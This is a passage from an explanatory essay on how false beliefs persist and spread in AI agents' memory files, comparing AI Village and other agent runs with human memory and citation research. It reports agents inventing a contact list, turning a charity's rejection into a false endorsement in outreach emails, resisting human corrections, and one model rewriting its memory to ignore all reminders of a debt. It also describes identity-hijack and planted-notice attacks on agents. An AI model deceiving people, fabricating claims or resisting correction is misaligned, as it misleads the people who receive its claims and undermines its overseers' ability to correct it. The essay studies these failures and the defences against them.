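In the AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, models from several companies work on shared goals and talk in group chats. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how the agents' memory works. An agent takes up to about 40 actions in a session. The software then prompts it to add to its memory, and a new session starts. The agent has to rewrite its memory to shorten it only when the memory exceeds a maximum length, which is uncommon.

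The software also requires a rewritten memory to have at least 7,500 characters. It rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempt to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. The minimum doesn't apply when the agent is only adding text.

Under this design, an old entry should stay word for word until a rewrite. A false entry can't get worse through repeated paraphrasing in the meantime, but it also has no regular occasion for repair. The agent can add a correction below it, and then both are in the memory. The minimum length protects against an agent that throws away almost everything, as Claude did with its Mt. Moon notes. But the software checks only the number of characters, so a long memory full of errors would pass. (Village agents have come to share false beliefs, and some have written scripts to catch their own mistakes.)

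### A false name in a memory file

The Agents of Chaos study followed three agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, that ran on the chat platform Discord for 22 days in February 2026. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits to their text files, 71 of them to files called MEMORY.md. The agents also wrote task lists, daily logs and long essays that no researcher had asked for.

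On 11 February an attacker took over Ash's identity. Ash rewrote its memory file twice, ten minutes apart. In the second version, Ash was still named "Amber" and the attacker still controlled the contents. Ash went back to its old name in a separate session, but there is no record of it overwriting the memory file there.

The agent's behaviour recovered, but as far as the record shows, the false entry stayed in the file. A person who tested Ash by asking its name would have concluded that the problem was over. The file could have brought "Amber" back if a later session loaded it with the false entry still there, but the published record doesn't show whether that happened.

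### What the runs have in common

None of these runs had a control in which the same agent played the same game with a different memory. Models, tools and instructions changed together, often because an agent had got stuck. Vending-Bench is a partial exception because it repeated every run five times and varied the size of the context window for one model. Controlled experiments that change only the memory are better for comparing designs.

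The cases are also a biased sample. Viewers remember three days at Mt. Moon and forget the wrong note that Claude corrected a minute later, so the typical false belief probably lasts much less time than the ones people write about. The durations are reported in hours, steps, turns and messages, so they can't be ranked.

Some of the accounts have the same weakness as the agents' memories. A Claude model wrote AI Digest's story of the day, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. The description of the memory mechanism, however, comes from the organisers. The introduction to Bau Lab's page misreports its 707 edits as 707 files.

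With those reservations, the first table compares the designs. A dash means that the published accounts leave the point open.

| Run | Who writes the memory, and when | Can the agent reopen the raw log? | Who else reads the memory? | What check exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon (early 2025) | Claude, at any time, plus a summary when the history is too long | No | A critic model | The critic, after each summary |
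| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Gemini sets goals; summaries every 100 turns, compressed every 1,000 | No, but the software keeps a map | A second copy of Gemini | The second copy, every 25 turns |
| Vending-Bench | The agent, whenever it chooses | Only the last 30,000 tokens, though it can reread emails | Nobody | Inventory and balance tools, if the agent uses them |
| Project Vend | Claudius, as it works | – | – | Objections from employees |
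| AI Village | Each agent, after about 40 actions | – | Other agents, if it shares files | A minimum length for rewrites |
| Agents of Chaos | Each agent, at any time | – | – | – |

A second model that read the same record prolonged some false beliefs and helped to end one. Agents seldom corrected themselves by going back to the evidence, and the clearest example is Gemini 2.0 Flash with its email. More often, a false belief ended by chance or lasted until the run was over.

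| False belief | Where it was | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude had cleared Mt. Moon | Knowledge base and strategy file | Part of 69 hours | The critic noticed a loop |
| The way on was at Cerulean City's southern wall | Knowledge base | Until the end of the run | A reset |
| Items on the ground were worthless (Opus 4.5) | Unclear | Over 50,000 steps | Claude picked up the card for no clear reason |
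| Impossible goals (Gemini) | Goals and summaries | "A very long time" | Not reported |
| No direction of movement worked (small model) | Notes | Over 1,800 turns | The hobbyist abandoned the run |
| The business had closed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Conversation | Until the end of the run | Nothing |
| The business had failed (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Conversation | Over 800 messages | The date on an email |
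| Claudius was a person | Conversation | About a day | Apparently an invented meeting |
| Ash's name was Amber | Memory file | Still there in the last recorded version | Ash changed back in another session, with no recorded correction to the file |

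## Human parallels: confused sources and circular citation

Claudius, the model that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, recorded a meeting that never took place and then used it to explain its behaviour. People make similar mistakes when they remember things they only imagined, or keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Groups can make a related mistake when several publications repeat one unfounded claim and each appears to confirm the others. Research on these human errors is much older than AI agents, but it helps explain errors in agents' notes only where the causes are similar.

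### Judging where a memory came from

A person who wonders whether they locked the front door may clearly remember turning the key. That memory could come from today, from yesterday, or from planning to do it. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for working out where a memory came from.

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people infer the origin of a memory from its features. Memories of things they saw or heard tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of things they imagined tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. A vivid image of the key turning therefore counts as evidence that it really turned. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay used a broader version of this account to explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes, why people come to remember fiction as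 fact, and why they mistake someone else's idea for their own.

The inference usually works, but it can fail when someone imagined a thing vividly or paid too little attention to a real event to remember the details.

### Names that became famous overnight

In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had students read out a list of names of people who weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, supposedly to test their pronunciation. The students then saw these names again, mixed with new names and names of moderately famous people like the runner Roger Bannister, and judged whether each was famous. The researchers reminded them that nobody on the first list was famous, so a student who remembered reading a name there knew the answer was no.

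| Names of people who were not famous | Called famous when tested at once | Called famous the next day |
|---|---|---|
| New | 21% | 8% |
| Read once | 12% | 16% |
| Read four times | 3% | 8% |

On the first day, having read a name made students less likely to call it famous. A day later, they were twice as likely to call a name famous if they had read it once as they were if it was new. The names still felt familiar, but the students had often forgotten why and mistook the familiarity for fame. They were more cautious about calling anyone famous on the second day, so the rise from 12% to 16% probably understates the effect. Only 12 students took each version of the test, so the percentages are rough.

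A second experiment suggests that forgetting was only part of the problem. Students read a longer list and took the fame test straight away. Those who judged only fame called 38% of the old names famous, compared with 32% of the new ones. Others also had to say, after each judgement, whether the name had been on the list, and they called only 20% of the old names famous and 23% of the new ones. The first group could presumably have remembered the list too, but often didn't try. Jacoby and colleagues concluded that using a memory and recalling its source are separate acts.

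This also applies well to agents. An agent can act on "81 inner tubes on the shelf" even though it could open Monday's log, which has the correct count of 18. The agent hasn't lost the correct count, but it has no particular reason to check the log.

People can also fail to take in the source in the first place. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), students whose attention was divided while they read the names were much worse at recognising them later. A memory product that rewrites "someone mentioned Alice was promoted" as a plain fact similarly drops the source when it stores the remark.

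### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People may keep a belief even after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all of them women, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave them scores that were fixed in advance, regardless of their answers, and later told them so. The students understood and accepted this, yet those given high scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given low scores.

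Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs about the world. They gave students files on two firefighters, one successful and one not. In half of the files the successful one preferred risky choices, and in the other half he preferred cautious ones. The students wrote an explanation of the pattern they saw. Most of them then learned that the researchers had made the evidence up. Finally, they estimated how much more often good firefighters would choose the risky option than bad ones, in percentage points:

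| What the files suggested | Students who still believed the files | Students who knew the evidence was invented |
|---|---|---|
| Good firefighters take risks | 51.8 | 36.0 |
| Good firefighters are cautious | −14.2 | −1.3 |

Students who had seen no files averaged 25.5. Learning that the files were fake narrowed the gap between the two groups from 66 points to 37, so more than half of the effect survived. Anderson and colleagues think the students' own explanations were partly responsible. Someone who has worked out why bold people make good firefighters still has that explanation after the files turn out to be fake, and it still sounds plausible.

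The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued more generally in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep track of the reasons for their beliefs. They form a belief from some evidence, then keep the belief and forget the evidence. When the evidence later turns out to be false, they don't realise that the belief depended on it. Harman thought forgetting reasons was mostly sensible, because remembering them for every belief would clutter the mind. He thought people should drop a belief when they think their reasons for it were bad, but not just because they can't remember them.

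The students in the firefighter experiment can hardly have forgotten files they had read in the same session. But they may have lost track of how much their explanations depended on those files. If so, Harman's account would be compatible with that of Anderson and colleagues.

Agents' notes often fit Harman's description. For example, "81 inner tubes on the shelf" records a conclusion without the tool output behind it. The entry "Stock will be 100, target met" is like the students' explanations because it can outlast the count of 81 it depends on. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) calls the alternative the foundations approach. An agent that follows it holds a belief only as long as it has a satisfactory reason for it, so it has to store its reasons along with its beliefs.

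### A source-monitoring test for language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a task that psychologists use with people. In some trials the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others it received only the first word and had to come up with the second. Afterwards it had to identify whether it had been given the second word or had produced it itself.

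When the question came straight after the word, all six models recognised their own words every time. They made more mistakes with supplied words, largely because they sometimes wrote a different word instead of copying the one they were given.

In a second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began. Without feedback on their answers, the models now correctly identified only 38% of their own words but 76% of the supplied ones. Guessing would have given 50% on each.

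A model that answers "supplied" every time scores 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without telling them apart, so the results don't show that the models remembered supplied words twice as well. The average over both kinds was 57%, not far above chance. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated a standard measure of how well each model separated the two kinds of word, regardless of its preference for one answer. It was close to zero for most models. The clear exception was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, which could tell them apart fairly well.

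Feedback brought the averages to 57% for both kinds of word, so on average it removed the preference for "supplied" without making the models better at the task. Individual models responded very differently. Llama 3.3 improved on the shorter list, while one small version of Gemma 3 started to get more answers wrong than right.

Ranjan and colleagues consider the advantage for supplied words consistent with Johnson and Raye's theory that people form more detailed memories of things they perceive. This seems doubtful, because more detailed memories of the supplied words should have let most of the models distinguish those words from their own, and most couldn't. A simple preference for one answer fits the results better.

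The test also differs from human memory because the "delay" was only more conversation, and the earlier pairs were supposed to remain in the model's context, where the answers were available. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default, so some early pairs may have been lost if a conversation outgrew it. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards. The newest, Llama 4, came out in April 2025, and the study included none of the leading commercial models that run most agents. The 38% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would fail to recognise its own words.

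The direction of the error still matters, because a model that mistakes its own words for the user's may treat its guesses as information it received. The agent in Waites's test made this kind of mistake when it took its compaction summary for a briefing from the system.

Memory files make it harder for a model to tell where information came from. In a conversation, markers show which turns belong to the user and which to the model. Those markers are usually lost when the model rewrites something into a memory file, so in a later session it has to infer an entry's origin from its features, much as people do with their memories. An exact date might make an entry look like a record of something observed, even if mem0 added the date.

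### How an unsourced claim gets a source

Losing track of a source does more damage when a claim passes between several writers, because a later writer can mistake a copy for confirmation. In November 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe gave the name citogenesis to a version of this that involves Wikipedia:

1. Someone adds a claim to an article without a source.
2. A journalist or author reads the article and repeats the claim in print.
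3. An editor finds the claim in print and cites it in the article as the source.
4. Other writers now find a claim with a respectable reference, and repeat it too.

The Casio F-91W, a digital watch, came out in 1989. In 2009 someone entered 1991 as its release year on Wikipedia, and in 2011 a BBC article gave the same wrong year. Enquiries to primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but the mistake was hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported on the case in 2019 as an example of citogenesis. They cited KSNV's report as the source for the correction.

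Deleting a false claim early doesn't always help. In 2007 an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada often call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Someone removed the claim in 2010, but it came back in 2015 with a source from 2011. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. The bicycle shop's deleted count could return in a similar way through the supplier's confirmation.

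### A belief built on four papers

Something similar can happen even in scientific journals, where authors give their sources and reviewers check the papers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres contain abnormal amounts of beta amyloid, a protein best known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they gave for it.

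Of the ten most important papers that reported relevant experiments, four supported the claim. All four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

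The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each. Nobody had refuted the critical papers, but most authors didn't mention them. Greenberg then simulated a literature in which authors cited the critical findings as readily as the supportive ones. In that simulation, five of the six critical papers became authorities too, as measured by the kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages.

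Some authors also changed the findings they cited. One of the critical papers had found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Another paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later one cited it as stating outright that the deposits come before other damage. Here experts dropped a hedge in a published paper, the same error that occurs in agents' memories.

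Greenberg also counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. There were 220,553 chains supporting the claim, and 63% of them ran through a single review article. The total exaggerates how often scientists repeated the claim, because chains multiply. If ten papers each cite the same three reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments, there are 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 chains from the ten papers to the experiments. But the total does illustrate how a reader could find support almost everywhere and still trace most of it back to four papers from one laboratory.

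Greenberg studied what scientists believed about the claim and ran no experiments to test whether it was true. He also chose the claim for its importance to patients, so his study can't show how common such distortions are. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on operations to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs, but it is not a neutral account, since it calls authors who cite each other "believers". Greenberg's case is probably extreme, because the imbalance was much smaller in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that papers that found harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

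### Agreement that adds no evidence

Confirmation can look independent because it comes from a different person. While researching *Roots* (1976), the writer Alex Haley told a group of experts in the Gambia his family's story about an ancestor called Kunta Kinte. They looked for an oral historian who could confirm it, and the man they found told Haley a very similar story. It later emerged that he was retelling what Haley had told the experts. The supplier's confirmation in the bicycle shop has the same flaw.

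A small calculation shows how much independence matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has either answer with equal probability, and that a reader who consults a document gets it right 80% of the time. If three readers consult separate documents, make their mistakes independently and all give the same answer, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%

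If only one of them consulted a document and the other two copied the answer, the chance is still 80%. Similarly, three matching notes in an agent's memory may be no stronger evidence than one.

Copies of the same model may not be independent even if none of them sees another's answer. Suppose that 15% of documents contain wording that misleads every copy, and that each copy errs separately on about 6% of the rest. Each copy is then right about 80% of the time. But when three copies agree, they are right only about 82.5% of the time, because the misleading documents cause most of their shared errors. Even a majority vote among a thousand copies could not be right more than 85% of the time.

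In a real but extreme example from Ranjan and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, tested without feedback, attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 separate runs. Anyone who checked one run by starting another would almost always have got the same wrong answer. The researchers had the model always pick its most likely output, which made the runs unusually alike, but some randomness would not have removed such a strong tendency.

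Human experts also share training and assumptions, as the researchers Greenberg studied evidently did. But they have usually read different things and made different mistakes, whereas two copies of a model have had the same training. The second copy of Gemini that watched the first one play Pokémon had the same training and the same record as the first. A different model should be a better check, although models that learned from much the same text can share false beliefs.

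### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent's log can be exact, which is its most useful difference from human memory. Jacoby's students could not reread their memory of the list, and it faded overnight. A log from Monday still contains the same count months later, if the software keeps it. But an exact log only solves the problem of forgetting. Students who could have remembered the list still made mistakes when nobody asked them about it, and a log doesn't help an agent that never opens it.

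Harman's argument about clutter also applies differently to agents than to people. A computer can easily store the reason for every note, but when the agent reads the notes, the reasons take up space in its context window and may distract it. An agent could therefore keep its reasons in a separate file and open it only when it doubts an entry, which people can't do with their memories.

Notes can also be edited, so the owner of the bicycle shop can delete a false entry, although entries based on it may remain. Ross's students could not simply delete their opinion of themselves, even when they knew it was baseless. Ross and colleagues found that they could generally remove the false self-image by explaining how beliefs can persist after the evidence for them is discredited. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a general warning that its memory may be wrong, like the one Zhan and colleagues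 tested, but the students had an easier task because they knew exactly which belief was in question.

Scientists and agents also differ in their motives. Greenberg points out that scientists have reasons to join a popular belief, because doing so helps them publish and win grants, and that negative results seldom give anyone a reason to write another paper. An agent has no career, so there is less reason to expect it to ignore contrary evidence for professional gain. Negative findings can also get more attention in an agent's notes than in the scientific literature. Scientists rarely cited the papers that found no amyloid, but the delivery agent rereads "The bridge route is closed" before every trip.

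Unlike most agents' memories, scientific papers list their references, which is how Greenberg could show that 220,553 chains led back largely to one laboratory. Someone who doubts the 81 in the bicycle shop's memory has no reference to follow.

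## False beliefs in documents that several agents share

An agent that works alone can mislead only its own later sessions. In a group, agents read one another's messages and files, so one agent's mistake can get into every agent's memory. Each agent then sees that the others agree, even if they all got the claim from the same source.

### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025 the agents of the AI Village set out to write a story, "Resonance", and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By June there were four of them: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers' own account, describes how they came to believe in a mailing list that never existed. It went roughly like this:

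1. One agent asserts something false. o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up.
2. The others copy the claim into their own memories. The agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and save them as facts.
3. A shared file seems to confirm the claim. Sonnet took o3's message as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
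4. The group builds work on the claim. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts.
5. The claim resists correction. Several people told the agents repeatedly that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents themselves and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues, and o3 eventually included some media outlets.

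After four days the agents finally accepted that there had never been a list.

The empty file probably helped sustain the false belief. A file with the right name and nothing in it looks like lost data, and an agent that thinks the data is lost will not learn much from failing to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is 90% sure the list exists and thinks each search would find an existing list half the time. Five failed searches should lower its confidence to 22%. If it instead thinks that something wiped the list, so that each search would succeed only 2% of the time, it should still be 89% sure after five failures. The rebuilt lists could have strengthened the belief, because an agent that opened one later would have found real addresses in it.

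In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes a habit of o3's that might explain where the list came from. When o3 lacked data, it often made up a placeholder, such as a name and password for a Twitter account, and later forgot that the placeholder was fake. Tekofsky found this habit in none of the other agents and does not connect it to the list.

AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* gives a second account, in a summary that was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. According to the summary, o3 reported digital fingerprints of files that did not exist. The summary places the search on 3 June, a week before the agents stopped looking for a venue, but the organisers place it afterwards, so the exact dates are uncertain.

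The page also reproduces a 13 June message about a related belief, that the agents had lost responses to their sign-up form. In it Adam, one of the organisers, told the agents that one of them had probably made this up, "and then you all recorded it to your memory". Three days later, according to the summary, Opus opened the form and found eight genuine sign-ups.

### A correction remembered as a conflict

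In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes another document that Village agents invented and then spent a day looking for. When people told them that it did not exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search and their discussions of whether the document was real, but neither was evidence that it existed.

Another model, Opus 4.5 (Claude Code), later wrote a history of the Village that called this a "formative moment", in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Opus 4.5 joined the Village on 26 January 2026, and AI Digest's profile of it, also model-written, reports that it once produced more than ten historical documents in a day. Kozobarich does not date the incident, which may even be a retelling of the contact list story. If it happened before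 Opus 4.5 joined, the model must have relied on other records.

The history records that people denied the document existed, but presents the denial as a reason to distrust them. An agent that reads it may learn to stand up to authority, which is worse than a single false belief because the agent could then resist the next correction too. Not every Village record describes the episode this way. The model-written summary in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire* mentions an agent-built timeline where visitors can trace the "collective hallucination saga" around Resonance.

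Kozobarich describes a milder case from a game in which the agents had to find saboteurs among themselves. They voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an administrator confirmed the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

### A rejection that became an endorsement

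In October 2025, the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the Claude models emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered. According to Tekofsky, two of its representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both explicitly declined.

Opus understood Heifer's reply. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also validated the tool, which gave them "social proof". Kozobarich reports that this claim then went into memory as something to mention in all future outreach. The claim grew stronger over dozens of emails. The table lists some versions by how strong they are, not necessarily in the order the agents wrote them.

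| What the emails claimed about Heifer | Who claimed it |
|---|---|
| It found the tool "valuable" | Sonnet 4.5 |
| It had tested the loading speed (o3 had done this) | Sonnet 4.5 |
| It saw potential for addiction recovery programmes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| It had fully adopted the tool | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| It had validated the tool and was "deploying globally" | Opus 4.1 |
| Its teams were checking over 100 million people and saving 90% of the screening time | Not specified |

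Opus 4.1's part in this is the most puzzling, because it wrote the emails despite having the contradictory information in every prompt. The software always included its memory, which contained both Sonnet's claim about social proof and the rejection that contradicted it. Tekofsky calls this doublethink and found no sign in the models' reasoning that they intended to lie.

Sonnet's misreading spread through the shared memory, which explains why all the Claudes named Heifer, but it may not explain why the claim grew. A few weeks later, the agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcasters. They had no shared false claim to start from, yet most of the Claudes began inventing things after five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. So the models seem prone to exaggerating in promotional emails even without a false claim in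 their shared memory.

The practical damage was small, because the agents also invented most of the email addresses. Of about 300 emails in the two campaigns, only a few dozen reached anyone, and AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

AI Digest's timeline of the Village, also summarised by Sonnet 4.5, reports that the emails to charities received "zero responses", which contradicts Tekofsky's account of the two rejections. The same model had earlier turned a rejection into an endorsement.

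### A loan and a "pressure campaign"

Newer models have done similar things. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed money on Manifold, a prediction market with its own currency. A pseudonymous observer, floomf2653, reports this in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* and links to the time-stamped logs.

On 6 August someone hacked Opus 4.6's Manifold account, and other users asked it to repay the loan. GLM-5.2, an agent whose job was to look after the agents' well-being, told the group that this was a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 edited its own memory, changing an instruction to ignore spam into one to ignore "ALL PRESSURE" connected with the loan. Any reminder of the debt could then count as more pressure, and the next day Opus 4.6 refused to repay even if someone gave it the full amount.

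Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.5 reread a message it had sent to one of the users, passing on a request for Opus 4.6 to send all its money to the lender. Opus 4.6 had declined, but Opus 4.5 had told only two other users. The message was genuine and accurate, but it did not fit the story that the agents had since recorded, so Opus 4.5 concluded that an impersonator had sent it, and GLM-5.2 agreed.

The observer believes that GLM-5.2's warning led Opus 4.6 to default. The timing fits, but the hack was real, so Opus 4.6 had reason to be suspicious even without the warning.

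### Talking a model out of a correct answer

The Village agents started with no reliable knowledge of a mailing list. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group can also override what a model already knows. They call this effect the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

Thirteen models first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. Each model then read a discussion in which other agents gave false evidence for a plausible wrong answer. In some groups, the agents had no assigned roles. In others, one agent stated the wrong answer and the rest played roles such as an expert who endorses it or a doubter who comes to accept it. The model then answered again, either immediately or in a new session where it saw only a summary of what it had concluded from the discussion.

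Xu and colleagues mainly measured the share of questions that a model got wrong after the discussion, out of those it had got right alone. The last three columns show this share.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Lost at once, no roles | Lost after a summary, no roles | Lost at once, with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 46% | 37% | 56% |
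| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32% | 53% | 49% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 67% | 48% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% | 85% | 99% |

Writing the discussion into memory usually weakened its effect, perhaps because a summary repeats less of the false evidence, but for Llama it strengthened the effect. The published figures for groups with roles after a summary are unreliable because they are inconsistent. According to them, GPT-5 lost only 1.67% of its correct answers but got 39.33% of all questions wrong, although losses that small could have raised its errors to 19% at most.

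Groups without roles became more persuasive as they grew, up to about seven agents. Groups with roles were most persuasive at six agents, and with nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues think so much coordinated agreement made the models suspicious, which is possible but still a guess.

In this study, a defence succeeds if it reduces the share of lost answers. When GPT-4o faced groups without roles, telling it to start from its own knowledge and justify any change cut that share from 46.0% to 17.8%. Telling it to analyse how the other agents were trying to persuade it cut the share to 26.5%.

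Training Llama only on examples of resisting false claims also worked, cutting its losses to groups with roles from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the group argued for the correct answer, Llama now got wrong 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that error rate to 1.1%, while losses to false claims stayed low, at 21.5%.

These defences would not have helped much with the contact list. An agent told to trust its own knowledge would have consulted its memory file, where it had saved what o3 said.

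### One false notice in a team of agents

Most agent teams produce something together, so a false claim can get into the work as well as the conversation. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied this in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

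How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the workers, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues model the spread much as one would model an infection. Let β be the chance per round that an agent adopts the false claim from one colleague who holds it, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again. While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

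β × ρ(A) > δ

A is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, measures how densely the agents are connected. If n agents all read one another, ρ(A) is n − 1. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the claim would die out among three such agents, where βρ(A) is 0.2, but spread among six, where it is 0.5. Adding readers can therefore make an error persist that would otherwise have died out, even if no agent becomes more gullible.

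The condition is only a rough guide. In a strict one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the formula never predicts growth, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues put false claims into the agents' messages. A false claim stated on its own rarely got into the final product. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it got into most of the final products in every framework but one.

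The study's defence is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends back contradictory ones for correction. Depending on the setting, it either labels uncertain claims as unverified or checks them against a knowledge base. A team succeeds in this study if its final product is free of the planted error, even if the team gets the rest of the task wrong.

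| Defence | Final products free of the error | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 101 | 13,212 |
| Filter, fastest setting | 89% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Filter, balanced setting | 93% | 179 | 30,947 |
| Filter, strict setting | 94% | 215 | 56,314 |

The abstract's improvement from 32% to over 89% therefore compares the filter with self-review, not with having no defence. The 32% also overstates how well self-review works, because it includes the bare claims, most of which would have failed anyway. For the disguised claims alone, the detailed results average about 6% with self-review and 86% with the fastest filter.

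In one framework, the filter's strict setting kept only 45% of final products clean on one combination of task and attack. When Xie and colleagues let the filter detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1% of final products were clean. Similarly, some models acted on entries despite Kwon's "unverified" labels.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. This is plausible, but their evidence is that the error appeared in more rounds when they intervened later. That would happen even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

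### Records that nobody reads

A group can also write down something true and useful and then ignore it. While the Village agents were searching for the contact list, they ignored the art that Gemini had made for their story and emailed to all of them. Kozobarich reports that agents write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and record lessons only to rediscover them later. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* describes a tool for searching the Village's past, in which an agent asks about a range of dates and another model answers from the full chat transcript. But Kozobarich finds that the group makes little practical use of it.

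Kozobarich compares this with *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment in which agents lived in a simulated world, gathered food and left written notes. Each agent died after at most 100 steps, but its notes could pass on what it had learned. In one version, the agents could write notes but not see any. These groups had the weakest collective memory, and their notes rarely built on earlier ones. But the researchers hid the notes from these agents, whereas the Village agents could have read theirs.

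The populations without visible notes also lasted longest, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the standard version. The researchers suspect that the agents did better because they had less to process. This is weak evidence, with only five runs of each version, but it suggests that a shared record can hinder the agents that read it even when nothing in it is false.

When notes were visible, about 41% of agents in a community read its notes, compared with 6% of outsiders. Part of that gap comes from the method, which used note exchange as one of the criteria for grouping agents into communities.

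Agents were better off not reading some of the notes. One agent wrote a warning that food was scarce in the south, and its reasoning showed that the warning was meant to keep other agents away so that it could have the area to itself. The warning would have kept any agent that believed it from finding out the truth, as the delivery agent's note about the closed bridge would have.

### When sharing corrects an error

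Sharing works best when one agent investigates and the others can check what it found. In the Village, o3 once announced that it had won a public vote on whether it should remain leader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

In February 2026 the agents also corrected a belief they had long shared, according to the model-written summary of that period. They thought only administrators could publish a website from the Village's GitHub account, where they kept their code. Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that whoever had created a project could publish it, and Adam confirmed this. Opus then published the group's new handbook this way, which showed everyone that the method worked. But the handbook contained the old belief, and Opus spent hours correcting it in 18 files. Another agent needed seven attempts to fix one section.

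An independent observation helps only if someone compares it with the shared claim. Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection from Heifer but still repeated the claimed endorsement. Two checks also aren't independent if they rest on the same evidence. In one Agents of Chaos case, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. According to Kozobarich, both had relied on the same sign of identity, which the attacker might have compromised, and they treated their agreement as extra confirmation.

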